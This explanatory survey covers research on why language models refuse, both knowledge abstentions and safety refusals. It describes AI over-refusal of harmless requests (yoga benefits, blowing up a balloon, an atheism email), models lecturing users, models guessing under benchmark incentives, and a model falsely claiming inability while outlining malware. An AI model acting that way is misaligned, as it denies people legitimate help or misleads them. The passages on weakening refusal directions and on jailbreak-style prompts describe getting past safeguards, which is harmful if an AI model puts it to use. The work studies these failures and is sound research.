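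A model's "I don't know" doesn't always reflect missing knowledge. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks instead. Without the instruction, it correctly answered 3√3. Features for role-playing as a child had strengthened the "I don't know" response, and so had a feature related to hard problems. The hard-problem feature was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered even when told it was a preschooler. Anthropic presents this result as preliminary, but it suggests that sorting refusals by their wording can misidentify their causes.

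### Evidence from other models

The idea that models have a signal for familiar names predates the work on Claude. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Some features indicated whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. One detected athletes the model knew. The paper's steering experiments made the model refuse questions about entities it knew, and invent details about unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused.

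That study tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, only in English. A later experiment, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, extended the tests to other languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet steering still worked on this wrong answer. This result and the Karpathy error suggest that the signal tracks whether the model has an answer about an entity more than whether that answer is correct.

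Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied more recent models, ten in all, from five families. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a score to every possible first word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that would begin a refusal:

Δ(*x*) = *z*(best opening for an answer) − *z*(best opening for a refusal)

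The model should answer the prompt *x* if Δ is zero or more and refuse if it is negative. This rule predicted what the models did in 97.6% of cases. Some of the questions were unanswerable, either because they had no definite answer or because the accompanying text lacked the necessary information. Δ tended to be lower for these than for answerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions were answerable. But Δ was still zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

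Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that push Δ up or down. Parts that favor answering were more common in the earlier layers, and parts that favor refusing were more common in the later ones. On questions that the models correctly refused, the running total favored answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, then shifted toward refusing. This later push toward refusing was often too weak. When the team amplified the parts that favor answering, refusals of answerable questions almost disappeared. Amplifying the parts that favor refusing reduced wrong answers but never came close to eliminating them.

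This seems to be the reverse of the finding in Claude, where refusing is the default and knowledge has to override it. The two findings may be compatible, since they concern different models and different kinds of questions. Nguyen and colleagues didn't study obscure facts, and many of their questions would have contained familiar names. Recognizing a name could switch off an early tendency to decline, leaving later layers to correct the mistake. But no experiment has tested this explanation yet, and Claude's default could equally reflect how Anthropic trained it.

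In either case, the models could make better use of the information they have. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the parts they had identified and used it to decide when to answer. It was right in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than Δ alone, and reduced the share of answerable questions refused from 32% to 12.7%.

### Why pretraining produces guesses

These studies describe how a model arrives at a guess, while Kalai and colleagues ask why it still guesses after training. They start with pretraining and distinguish facts that follow a pattern from facts that don't. A model can learn spelling from many examples and apply it to new words, but it can't work out one person's birthday from a thousand other people's.

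For facts of this kind, they prove a lower limit on how often a pretrained model makes errors:

error rate ≥ *s* − *δ* − *ε*

Here *s* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. The remainder, *ε*, is small when there is plenty of data and each question has many possible wrong answers, as questions about birthdays do. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of all birthday facts wrong.

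The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. If a birdwatcher's list contains many species seen only once, the birdwatcher has probably missed many more. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a model's training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model that imitates the text will state some of those too.

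The theorem assumes training data without errors, so real data could lead to more errors. But it applies only to pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues describe another kind of program, which would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would, however, imitate human writing poorly. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

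### Why guessing pays, and when it stops paying

Post-training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers want high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a finer scale, but admitting ignorance could still score lower than a partly false answer.

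The argument takes only a line of arithmetic. Suppose the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. The expected score from guessing is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Declining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever *p*, the chance of being right, is above zero. A model that picks a random date for 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and make about 997 false statements, but it will still outscore a model that declines all 1,000. Connecting the model to a search engine raises *p* for many questions, but guessing still scores better than declining when the search fails.

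Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *k* points. Guessing has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*k*, which is above zero when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and setting the penalty at *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Then 1 + *k* = 1/(1 − *t*), so *k*/(1 + *k*) = *t*, and the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points from answering, so it should answer. One that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and should say that it doesn't know. At 75% the two options are worth the same. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

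Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea that the American SAT once used. What is newer in the proposal is stating the threshold in the instructions for each question. If the penalty is secret, a model that often declines and one that rarely does can each be best under some penalty, and developers could argue endlessly about which penalty is fair. If the instructions state it, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it declines. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the proposal published in *Nature*, calls these "open rubric" evaluations and recommends adding them to the established benchmarks, because separate tests for hallucination seldom reach the leaderboards.

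The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows how to maximize a test score and doesn't establish why any particular model guessed. To explain that, Kalai and colleagues assume that developers optimize for the benchmarks. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, now an old model. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities it gave for its answers matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good responses. This fits the argument, but post-training changes many things besides the incentive to guess.

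Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover ambiguous questions. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model describes cellphones, the reply may be useless even if every statement in it is true. A benchmark that penalized false statements could therefore reduce hallucinations without making models better at asking what the user meant.

### Training on a model's own errors

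Teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer is harder than teaching it to refuse harmful requests, because the right examples depend on the model. A developer can use one list of harmful requests for years, but a list of questions that a model can't answer goes out of date with the next model. Training on a wrong list teaches the model to decline questions it can answer or to attempt ones it can't.

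R-Tuning, a method from 2023, uses a model's own mistakes to decide which training examples should express uncertainty. The developer asks the model questions whose answers are known. If the model answers correctly, the training example pairs the answer with a statement of certainty. If it answers incorrectly, the example expresses uncertainty. The developer then fine-tunes the model on both groups, hoping it will learn to tell which new questions it can answer correctly.

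Weaknesses in R-Tuning's labels help explain the methods that have since replaced it. R-Tuning counts a lucky guess as knowledge. Two very similar questions can get opposite labels because the model happened to answer one correctly, so its training examples contradict each other. Fine-tuning also changes what the model can answer, so some questions labeled "unsure" become answerable during training while the examples still train it to express uncertainty. All of these problems can lead to over-refusal.

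CRaFT, which followed in 2024, tries to correct these faults. It considers how certain the model is as well as whether it is correct, and removes examples where the two conflict. It also runs a trial round of fine-tuning to see how the model's knowledge changes, so that questions the model is learning to answer no longer serve as examples of what it doesn't know.

More recent methods replace fixed examples with rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some credit for "I don't know" in experiments that included mathematics problems. A moderate amount of credit reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This is some of the evidence the incentive argument lacked, since changing the scoring changed how often models were wrong.

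A reward of this kind fixes a single level of caution. TruthRL, for instance, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error, which by the formula above teaches a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may suit a trivia game but not a question about drug doses. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains one model to follow whatever confidence target its instructions give, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. In the paper's experiments, the model largely kept its general abilities, and its confidence was about as accurate as that of models trained with competing methods.

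### Asking the refused questions again

A model with a high refusal rate may be declining questions it could answer correctly, so the rate doesn't show that the model recognizes the limits of its knowledge. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this in two passes. In the first, the model may answer or decline each question. The second repeats only the questions it declined and requires an answer.

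Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. It declines the other 40, and when it has to answer them, it gets 36 wrong. Its error rate is 90% on the questions it declined and 50% on the rest, so it was declining the harder ones. If the rates had been equal, its choice of which questions to decline would have been no better than random.

Pan and colleagues summarize the result in a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing each question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A value of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means there is no relation. A negative value would mean it tends to refuse the questions it is more likely to get right.

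The test doesn't observe these probabilities, only whether the model refused and whether its answer was wrong. Pan and colleagues therefore assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to refuse and one for the tendency to be wrong, and that the pair follows a bivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions). They find the correlation *ρ* between the scores that best fits the four observed counts: refused and wrong, refused and right, answered and wrong, answered and right. The index is then

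Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(*ρ*/2)

They tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows some of their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions chosen to be difficult. The first three columns of figures are percentages from the first pass, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 | 85 | 6 | 0.52 |
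| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 93 | 5 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 74 | 21 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 50 | 34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38 | 36 | 26 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 42 | 39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 6 | 60 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 41 | 51 | 0.12 |

Every model in the table refused somewhat more readily when it was likely to be wrong, but even the best were far from perfect. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index between models, and model size was not strongly related to the index. The developer mattered more. The two Claude models scored highest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models all scored lower than their accuracy would predict. In the one comparison available, Qwen3-32B scored 0.34 whether or not it reasoned before answering, although other work has found that training for reasoning can weaken abstention.

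Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. It refused 93% of these questions, while GPT-4.1 refused only 6%. A strong default in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a weak or absent one in GPT-4.1 would explain the difference. If so, the Claude circuit is a poor guide to models from other companies.

Telling models to be more careful changed how many questions they refused more than it improved their ability to pick the right ones to refuse. Pan and colleagues tried four sets of instructions that encouraged refusal to different degrees. In the five models for which they report the comparison, the refusal rate changed a great deal and the index relatively little.

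Supporting text could even make models perform worse. Five models averaged 0.48 on questions about Wikipedia facts that they had to recall from training. The average was 0.24 when the test also included questions with contradictory passages, and 0.32 when it also included questions with passages that lacked the answer. Similarly, Su and Cardie found that retrieved passages made models less likely to ask for clarification when questions were ambiguous.

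The SimpleQA results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. With no penalty for errors, GPT-4.1 scores 34 points per 100 questions and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 9. With a penalty of 1 for each error, GPT-4.1 falls to −26 and Sonnet 4 stays just above zero. With the penalty of 3 that goes with a 75% threshold, both score below zero, so a program that declined every question would beat them. Neither model was told about these penalties, so the comparison doesn't show how well they could have adapted.

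The index needs about 25% more questions than simpler measures to give equally stable results, and for one model, Gemma 3 12B, the paper reports a value outside the stated margin of error. Pan and colleagues also warn that the index may not extend to safety refusals. A model that refuses to write a burglary tutorial may be able to write one, so forcing it to answer would not show whether it was right to refuse.

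Figures for models from 2026 are less informative because, without a second pass, they can't show how many of the questions a model declined it could have answered. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge, reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. According to the website Live in the Future, the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% and declined at most 6%. The ranking of the companies resembles the one Pan and colleagues found, though all three models already have successors.

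## Why models refuse harmful prompts

A model may be unable to answer a question because it lacks a fact, such as someone's birthday, but its developer decides whether it should explain how burglars get past a lock. Some of these decisions have little to do with danger. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models word their refusals, quotes Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, declining to write an email encouraging atheism because it might count as propaganda. Such an email would hurt nobody, and another developer might want its model to write it. Understanding a safety refusal therefore requires knowing what the developer forbids and how well training teaches the model those rules.

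### Policies, examples and preferences

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec, a public document, the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the current version of October 29, 2026, lists five values behind the document, including minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. OpenAI sets these boundaries, and both users and companies that build products on its models can direct the models only within them.

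A model can respond to a harmful prompt with a safe completion, which serves the user's underlying need but leaves out the harmful details. For example, a model asked to break into an account might explain how users can secure their own. In an October 2025 version of its guidelines, OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to follow instructions except in categories that "require refusal or safe completion". A safe completion still counts as a refusal because it withholds the requested answer, though a reader looking for "I can't" could miss it.

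OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first draft, already discouraged needless refusals and marked "I can't help with that" as a poor reply to a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the current version with its predecessor and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the current version presumably still favors safe completions. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples are too clear-cut to give a model much guidance on difficult requests.

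Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a "constitution" of behavioral principles, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' documents. The company wants the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. When Anthropic introduced the method in 2022, it had a model compare responses with the principles, a job that human raters had usually done.

Models don't necessarily follow the policies their developers publish. *SpecEval* points to significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

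Developers train a model to follow a refusal policy partly by including refusals of harmful requests in its fine-tuning examples. A few hundred refusals may be enough. *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned models that had no previous assistant training on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals. Afterward, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B complied with at most 2% of the harmful requests in two standard tests.

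In preference training, raters who cared only about helpfulness would prefer a good burglary tutorial to an apology, so developers also need comparisons that favor the refusal. Neither examples nor preferences directly specify which requests the policy prohibits. The model has to infer this from requests on both sides of the boundary, and it can learn to rely on the wrong feature to tell them apart.

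Some refusals come from the provider's safety filter rather than the model. In about 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues tested, the filter blocked the request or the reply, and the user got no text from the model. The figure was 9.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Studying a model's activations can't explain these cases.

### One direction, then several

For refusals that come from the model itself, the best-known evidence from its internals is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They studied 13 open chat models, all now old, from five families. For each model, they computed a refusal direction *d* from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.

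They then added the direction to the models' activations on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse requests they normally answered. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Weakening the direction made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The developers of the Qwen and Yi models used fine-tuning to teach safety, while those of the Llama and Gemma models used preference training. A single direction controlled refusal in both groups, so the direction doesn't seem to be a by-product of one training method.

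The direction can also predict refusals. A prompt's position along it is

*s*(*q*) = (*x*(*q*) · *d*) / |*d*|

where *x*(*q*) is again the activation for the prompt *q*. In the earlier two-number example, *d* was (4, 0), so an activation of (5, 2) scores 5 and one of (1, 2) scores 1. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, calculated such scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful prompts that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered had almost no scores in common. Maskey and colleagues also cite later work that found parallel refusal directions across languages and, with some complications, in models trained to reason.

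Two later findings changed the picture. A subtraction of two averages can produce only one direction, so it can't reveal whether there are others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a different method, which starts with a candidate direction and adjusts it step by step according to its effects. They found several independent directions that influence refusal. They also found cones, which contain every mixture of a few basic directions *v*₁ to *v*ₖ in positive proportions:

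*d* = *λ*₁*v*₁ + *λ*₂*v*₂ + … + *λ*ₖ*v*ₖ, where no *λ* is negative and at least one is above zero

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, so a single direction doesn't fully explain it. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because interfering with one mechanism could be enough to change whether the model refuses.

Their work also shows that changing a model's activations along one direction can alter the effect of another direction at right angles to it, because the later layers are nonlinear. Two such directions have a cosine similarity of 0, so a low similarity is weak evidence that two mechanisms are separate unless steering experiments support that conclusion.

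The other finding, which Maskey and colleagues attribute to Zhao and colleagues (2025), is that models encode harmfulness and refusal as separable structures. The original calculation of the direction couldn't separate the two, because the harmful prompts were also the ones to refuse. So in Gemma's reply about yoga, the added direction could have made the model treat yoga as harmful and refuse for that reason, or it could have produced the refusal itself, with the model then supplying a reason that sounded suitable.

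If recognizing harm is separate from refusing, a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, or refuse a request that it doesn't represent as harmful. These failures would need different remedies. A model that complies despite recognizing harm needs a stronger link between that recognition and refusal. If a model refuses a request it has correctly assessed as harmless, more training on what is harmful might not help.

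### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The most familiar fault of safety training is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless prompts that contain alarming words. A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for *Refuse without Refusal* declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, just as it declined to explain how to blow up a house.

The paper describes a prompt *x* as carrying two signals:

*φ*(*x*) = *φ*sem(*x*) + *φ*surf(*x*)

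The first part of the formula stands for what the user means, and the second for surface features such as the words "blow up". Nobody has measured the two parts separately, and the formula is only a way of thinking about the problem. In training data, harmful meanings and alarming words usually occur together, so a model can learn to refuse by relying on either. The balloon question shows that this model relied on the words.

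The alarming words may also be in a text that the user wants the model to work on. Maskey and colleagues give the example of a request to analyze the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Another of their examples contains no alarming words. It is a request to decrypt a message in a simple cipher, and the decrypted message is "whole but though red wine". Presumably the task itself seems suspicious.

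If over-refusals are ordinary safety refusals triggered by harmless prompts, the two should have the same direction inside the model. Maskey and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with tasks that included translation, sentiment analysis and decryption. They computed one direction from harmful prompts the model refused and another from harmless prompts it refused, using harmless prompts it answered as the baseline for both.

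The cosine similarity between the general refusal direction and the over-refusal direction was 0.41 in a middle layer, which is far above chance but well below 1, the value for identical directions. The over-refusal direction also varied with the task. A translation request that the model wrongly refused had an activation close to those of the translation requests it answered, rather than in a region shared by all refusals. Weakening the general refusal direction is a poor remedy for over-refusal because it reduced correct refusals more than it reduced over-refusals.

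The two kinds of refused prompt came from different collections and were worded differently, so some of the apparent difference between the refusals may come from the texts themselves. A classifier could tell the prompts apart as early as the first layer, before the model had done much processing. Maskey and colleagues partly acknowledge this weakness. The study also covers only one model, from 2024.

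### Training on the reason alone

*Refuse without Refusal* examines whether over-refusal comes from either part of a typical training refusal, the stock sentence or the reason. The researchers rewrote their 256 refusals in several versions. One kept both parts, one kept only the stock sentence, and one kept only the reason. In another, the reason named the requested act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", rather than referring vaguely to "this kind of behavior". They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each version.

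The table gives the percentage of prompts that the models complied with. Lower is better for AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which contain harmful prompts, and higher is better for XSTest and OKTest, which contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Training refusals | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
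| Llama 3.1 8B | Stock sentence and reason | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stock sentence only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reason only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reason that names the act | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | Stock sentence and reason | 1 | 0 | 49 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B | Stock sentence only | 5 | 1 | 56 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | Reason only | 4 | 6 | 75 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B | Reason that names the act | 6 | 8 | 83 | 85 |

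Leaving out the stock sentence reduced over-refusal. On XSTest, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 39% to 71% for Llama and from 49% to 75% for Mistral. Naming the act reduced over-refusal further.

The paper describes the models trained on reasons alone as comparably safe, and on most measures they were. On four sets of harder prompts, many designed to get around safety training, these models complied with an average of 20% (Llama) and 15% (Mistral), compared with 21% and 16% for the models trained on both parts. They were slightly less safe on direct harmful requests, where Mistral's compliance rose from 1% to 4% on AdvBench and from 0% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct.

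Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is. Given 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless lookalikes, by these figures Mistral would answer about 24 more of the harmless prompts and three to six more of the harmful ones. Those extra harmful answers could be acceptable if they gave tips on shoplifting, but hardly if they gave help with a weapon.

The effect seems to come from the fixed wording more than from the apology. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to safety, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest prompts. It answered more of them (55%) when the refusals used fifteen different sentences than when they repeated a single one. It also answered more when the stock sentence came at the end of the refusal than when it came at the beginning.

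This is likely because a model writes from left to right. If every refusal in training opens the same way, the model has to decide whether to use that opening before it has written anything about the request, and an alarming word is an easy cue. The researchers examined which words in the XSTest prompts most influenced Llama. After training on both parts, the most influential words were risky-sounding in 61% of prompts. After training on reasons alone, they were words that mattered to the request's meaning in 99%. The classifications were manual and covered only 79 prompts.

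To test the link to particular words, the researchers ran another experiment in which they added the stock sentence only to refusals of requests that contained one chosen word. With "shoot" as the chosen word, Llama answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting, such as questions about photography, compared with 88% when no refusal had the stock sentence. Compliance fell for all five words they tried. The effect sometimes extended beyond the chosen word. The share of harmless prompts about money that were answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the stock sentence accompanied a different word.

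Leaving out the stock sentence also helped when the researchers put example refusals in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models, and general abilities changed little. But the main experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) and a small amount of training data. Leading models get far more post-training, which may already correct part of the problem or add to it.

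### How models word their refusals

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models or model settings and used GPT-5.5 to classify the replies. The models declined 77% of the time, ranging from 47% for requests for specialized advice to 95% for requests about violent crimes. GPT-5.5 also recorded whether each refusal gave a reason and, if so, whether the reason was ethics or law, the model's own rules, or a lack of ability. The table shows the results for nine models, as percentages of each model's refusals.

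| Model | No reason | Ethics or law | Model's own rules | Lack of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68 | 18 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 89 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 73 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 75 | 21 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 | 77 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 92 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3 | 9 | 87 | 3 | 1 |

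The three models that usually gave no reason are the oldest in the comparison, from 2024, and they relied on templates. Of GPT-4o's refusals without a reason, 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models mostly gave reasons and rarely apologized. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, compared with 0% to 4% for those from early 2026. The move from templates to reasons is clearest at OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, also from 2024, already tended to pass judgment on requests, so age alone doesn't explain the difference.

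Newer models also offer a useful alternative more often when they refuse, as safe completion calls for. GPT-4o did so in 7% of its refusals, GPT-5.3 in 39% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 44%.

Giving reasons for a refusal becomes a problem when the model lectures the user. GPT-4o described the user's request as wrong in 4% of its refusals, and GPT-5.3 in 61%. Models did this about 40% of the time even when the prompt concerned suicide or self-harm, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. Li and colleagues didn't test how users react, but they cite earlier research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones, so returning to brief template refusals would not solve the problem. A model can explain that a method is dangerous without condemning the person who asked.

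A template refusal with no explanation leaves its cause unclear, partly because "can't" can mean either a lack of ability or a lack of permission. The cause was rarely in doubt in this experiment because the researchers had chosen harmful prompts, but in ordinary conversations the request doesn't always make it clear. If a model replied "I can't assist with that request" when asked for John Smith's address, the cause could be the ambiguous name, missing knowledge or the potential harm of sharing the address.

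Two of the researchers agreed on the label for all 77 refusals that they both checked, while von Recum and colleagues' annotators often disagreed. This may be partly because the researchers could record "no reason", while the annotators had to guess unstated reasons. The two researchers had also developed the categories together, which may also have helped them agree.

A stated reason is better evidence of why a model refused than a template refusal is, but it can be false. When a user asked Zephyr 7B, an older open model, for malware disguised as a legitimate app, it replied that it wasn't capable of writing code, then outlined the steps for making the malware.

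## Whether knowledge and safety refusals share an internal signal

A model's stated reason for refusing can be false, so researchers have looked for the reason in its activations. They have asked whether a model relies on the same internal signal when it declines to name the author of *Starlight Reverie* as when it declines to write a burglary tutorial. If it does, training or steering aimed at one kind of refusal could change the other, and a direction computed from harmful prompts would partly reflect missing knowledge. If the signals are separate, developers could adjust each kind of refusal without affecting the other. The studies that compare the two directly all date from 2026, and their results conflict.

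### Sets of four matched prompts

Questions about unknown facts usually differ from dangerous requests in topic, length and wording, so a comparison of their activations can easily measure the wrong thing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, dealt with this by writing prompts in sets of four. In an example from their instructions, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number:

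- for a character in a novel, who has no number to find (knowledge refusal);
- for a named person who lives in the user's apartment building (safety refusal);
- for the Library of Congress (the answerable partner of the knowledge prompt);
- for the building's management office (the answerable partner of the safety prompt).

GPT-4o mini wrote the prompts from templates on 20 topics. Automatic checks reduced 600 candidate pairs to 269 complete sets of four. The team then kept a set only if all six models in the main study refused the two prompts they should refuse and answered the other two, leaving 213 sets. This filter makes the comparison cleaner but also removes the doubtful cases, where the two kinds of refusal might behave differently.

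Three of the six models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which date from 2024 and are now old. The other three were copies of these that the team had trained further on both kinds of refusal. The team later repeated the main measurements on two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

For each layer, Son and colleagues subtracted the activation for each answerable prompt from the activation for its refused partner and averaged the differences. This gave them a knowledge direction and a safety direction. In all eight models, the highest cosine similarity between the two directions across layers was between 0.70 and 0.79, far above chance. The similarity also stayed fairly high in later layers.

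The table shows these similarities and the results of a second test, in which the team trained a simple classifier to tell refused prompts from answerable ones. "Safety to knowledge" means the team trained the classifier on safety prompts and their partners, then tested it on knowledge prompts. The last four columns give the share of prompts it classified correctly, and guessing would score 0.5.

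| Model | Cosine similarity | Knowledge to knowledge | Safety to safety | Safety to knowledge | Knowledge to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained further | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained further | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
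| Gemma 2 9B, trained further | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The similarity could still come partly from the prompts. In the phone number example, both answerable prompts replace an individual with an institution. If many sets make the same swap, the knowledge and safety directions will both contain the difference between people and institutions, which is unrelated to refusing. Son and colleagues checked whether the shared templates alone could explain their result and found that the refused prompts in a set had slightly less similar activations than the answerable ones. This is a reasonable check on the templates, but it doesn't rule out that the similarity comes from a change both pairs share.

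The topics, which include malware, weapons and forged documents, raise another doubt. Each knowledge prompt has the same form as its safety partner, so a model asked how to do something suspicious to an invented target may refuse because the request looks harmful rather than because the target doesn't exist. The filter checked only that the models refused, so it couldn't rule this out. The problem may be small, since the team forbade words such as "hack" and "illegally" in the prompts and reviewed 75 of the sets by hand. A separate collection of 125 matched examples, based on the XSTest prompts, gave a similarity of 0.76 in Qwen3.5 9B, close to the 0.78 from the original sets.

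### Common and specific parts

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part common to both kinds of refusal and a part specific to one. With each direction scaled to length 1, the common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. Both figures follow from the cosine similarity, so they are not further evidence that the two kinds of refusal share most of their signal.

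Let *u* be the knowledge direction and *v* the safety direction, each scaled to a length of 1. The team took the line halfway between the two arrows as the common direction. The part of each arrow that lies along this line is the average of the two arrows, and what remains is half the difference between them:

common part = (*u* + *v*)/2

specific part = (*u* − *v*)/2 for knowledge, and (*v* − *u*)/2 for safety

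The squared length of the common part is (*u* · *u* + 2 *u* · *v* + *v* · *v*)/4. Both *u* · *u* and *v* · *v* equal 1, and *u* · *v* is the cosine similarity, so this comes to (1 + cos)/2. The same steps with a minus sign give (1 − cos)/2 for the specific part. Therefore

length of the common part = √((1 + cos)/2)

length of the specific part = √((1 − cos)/2)

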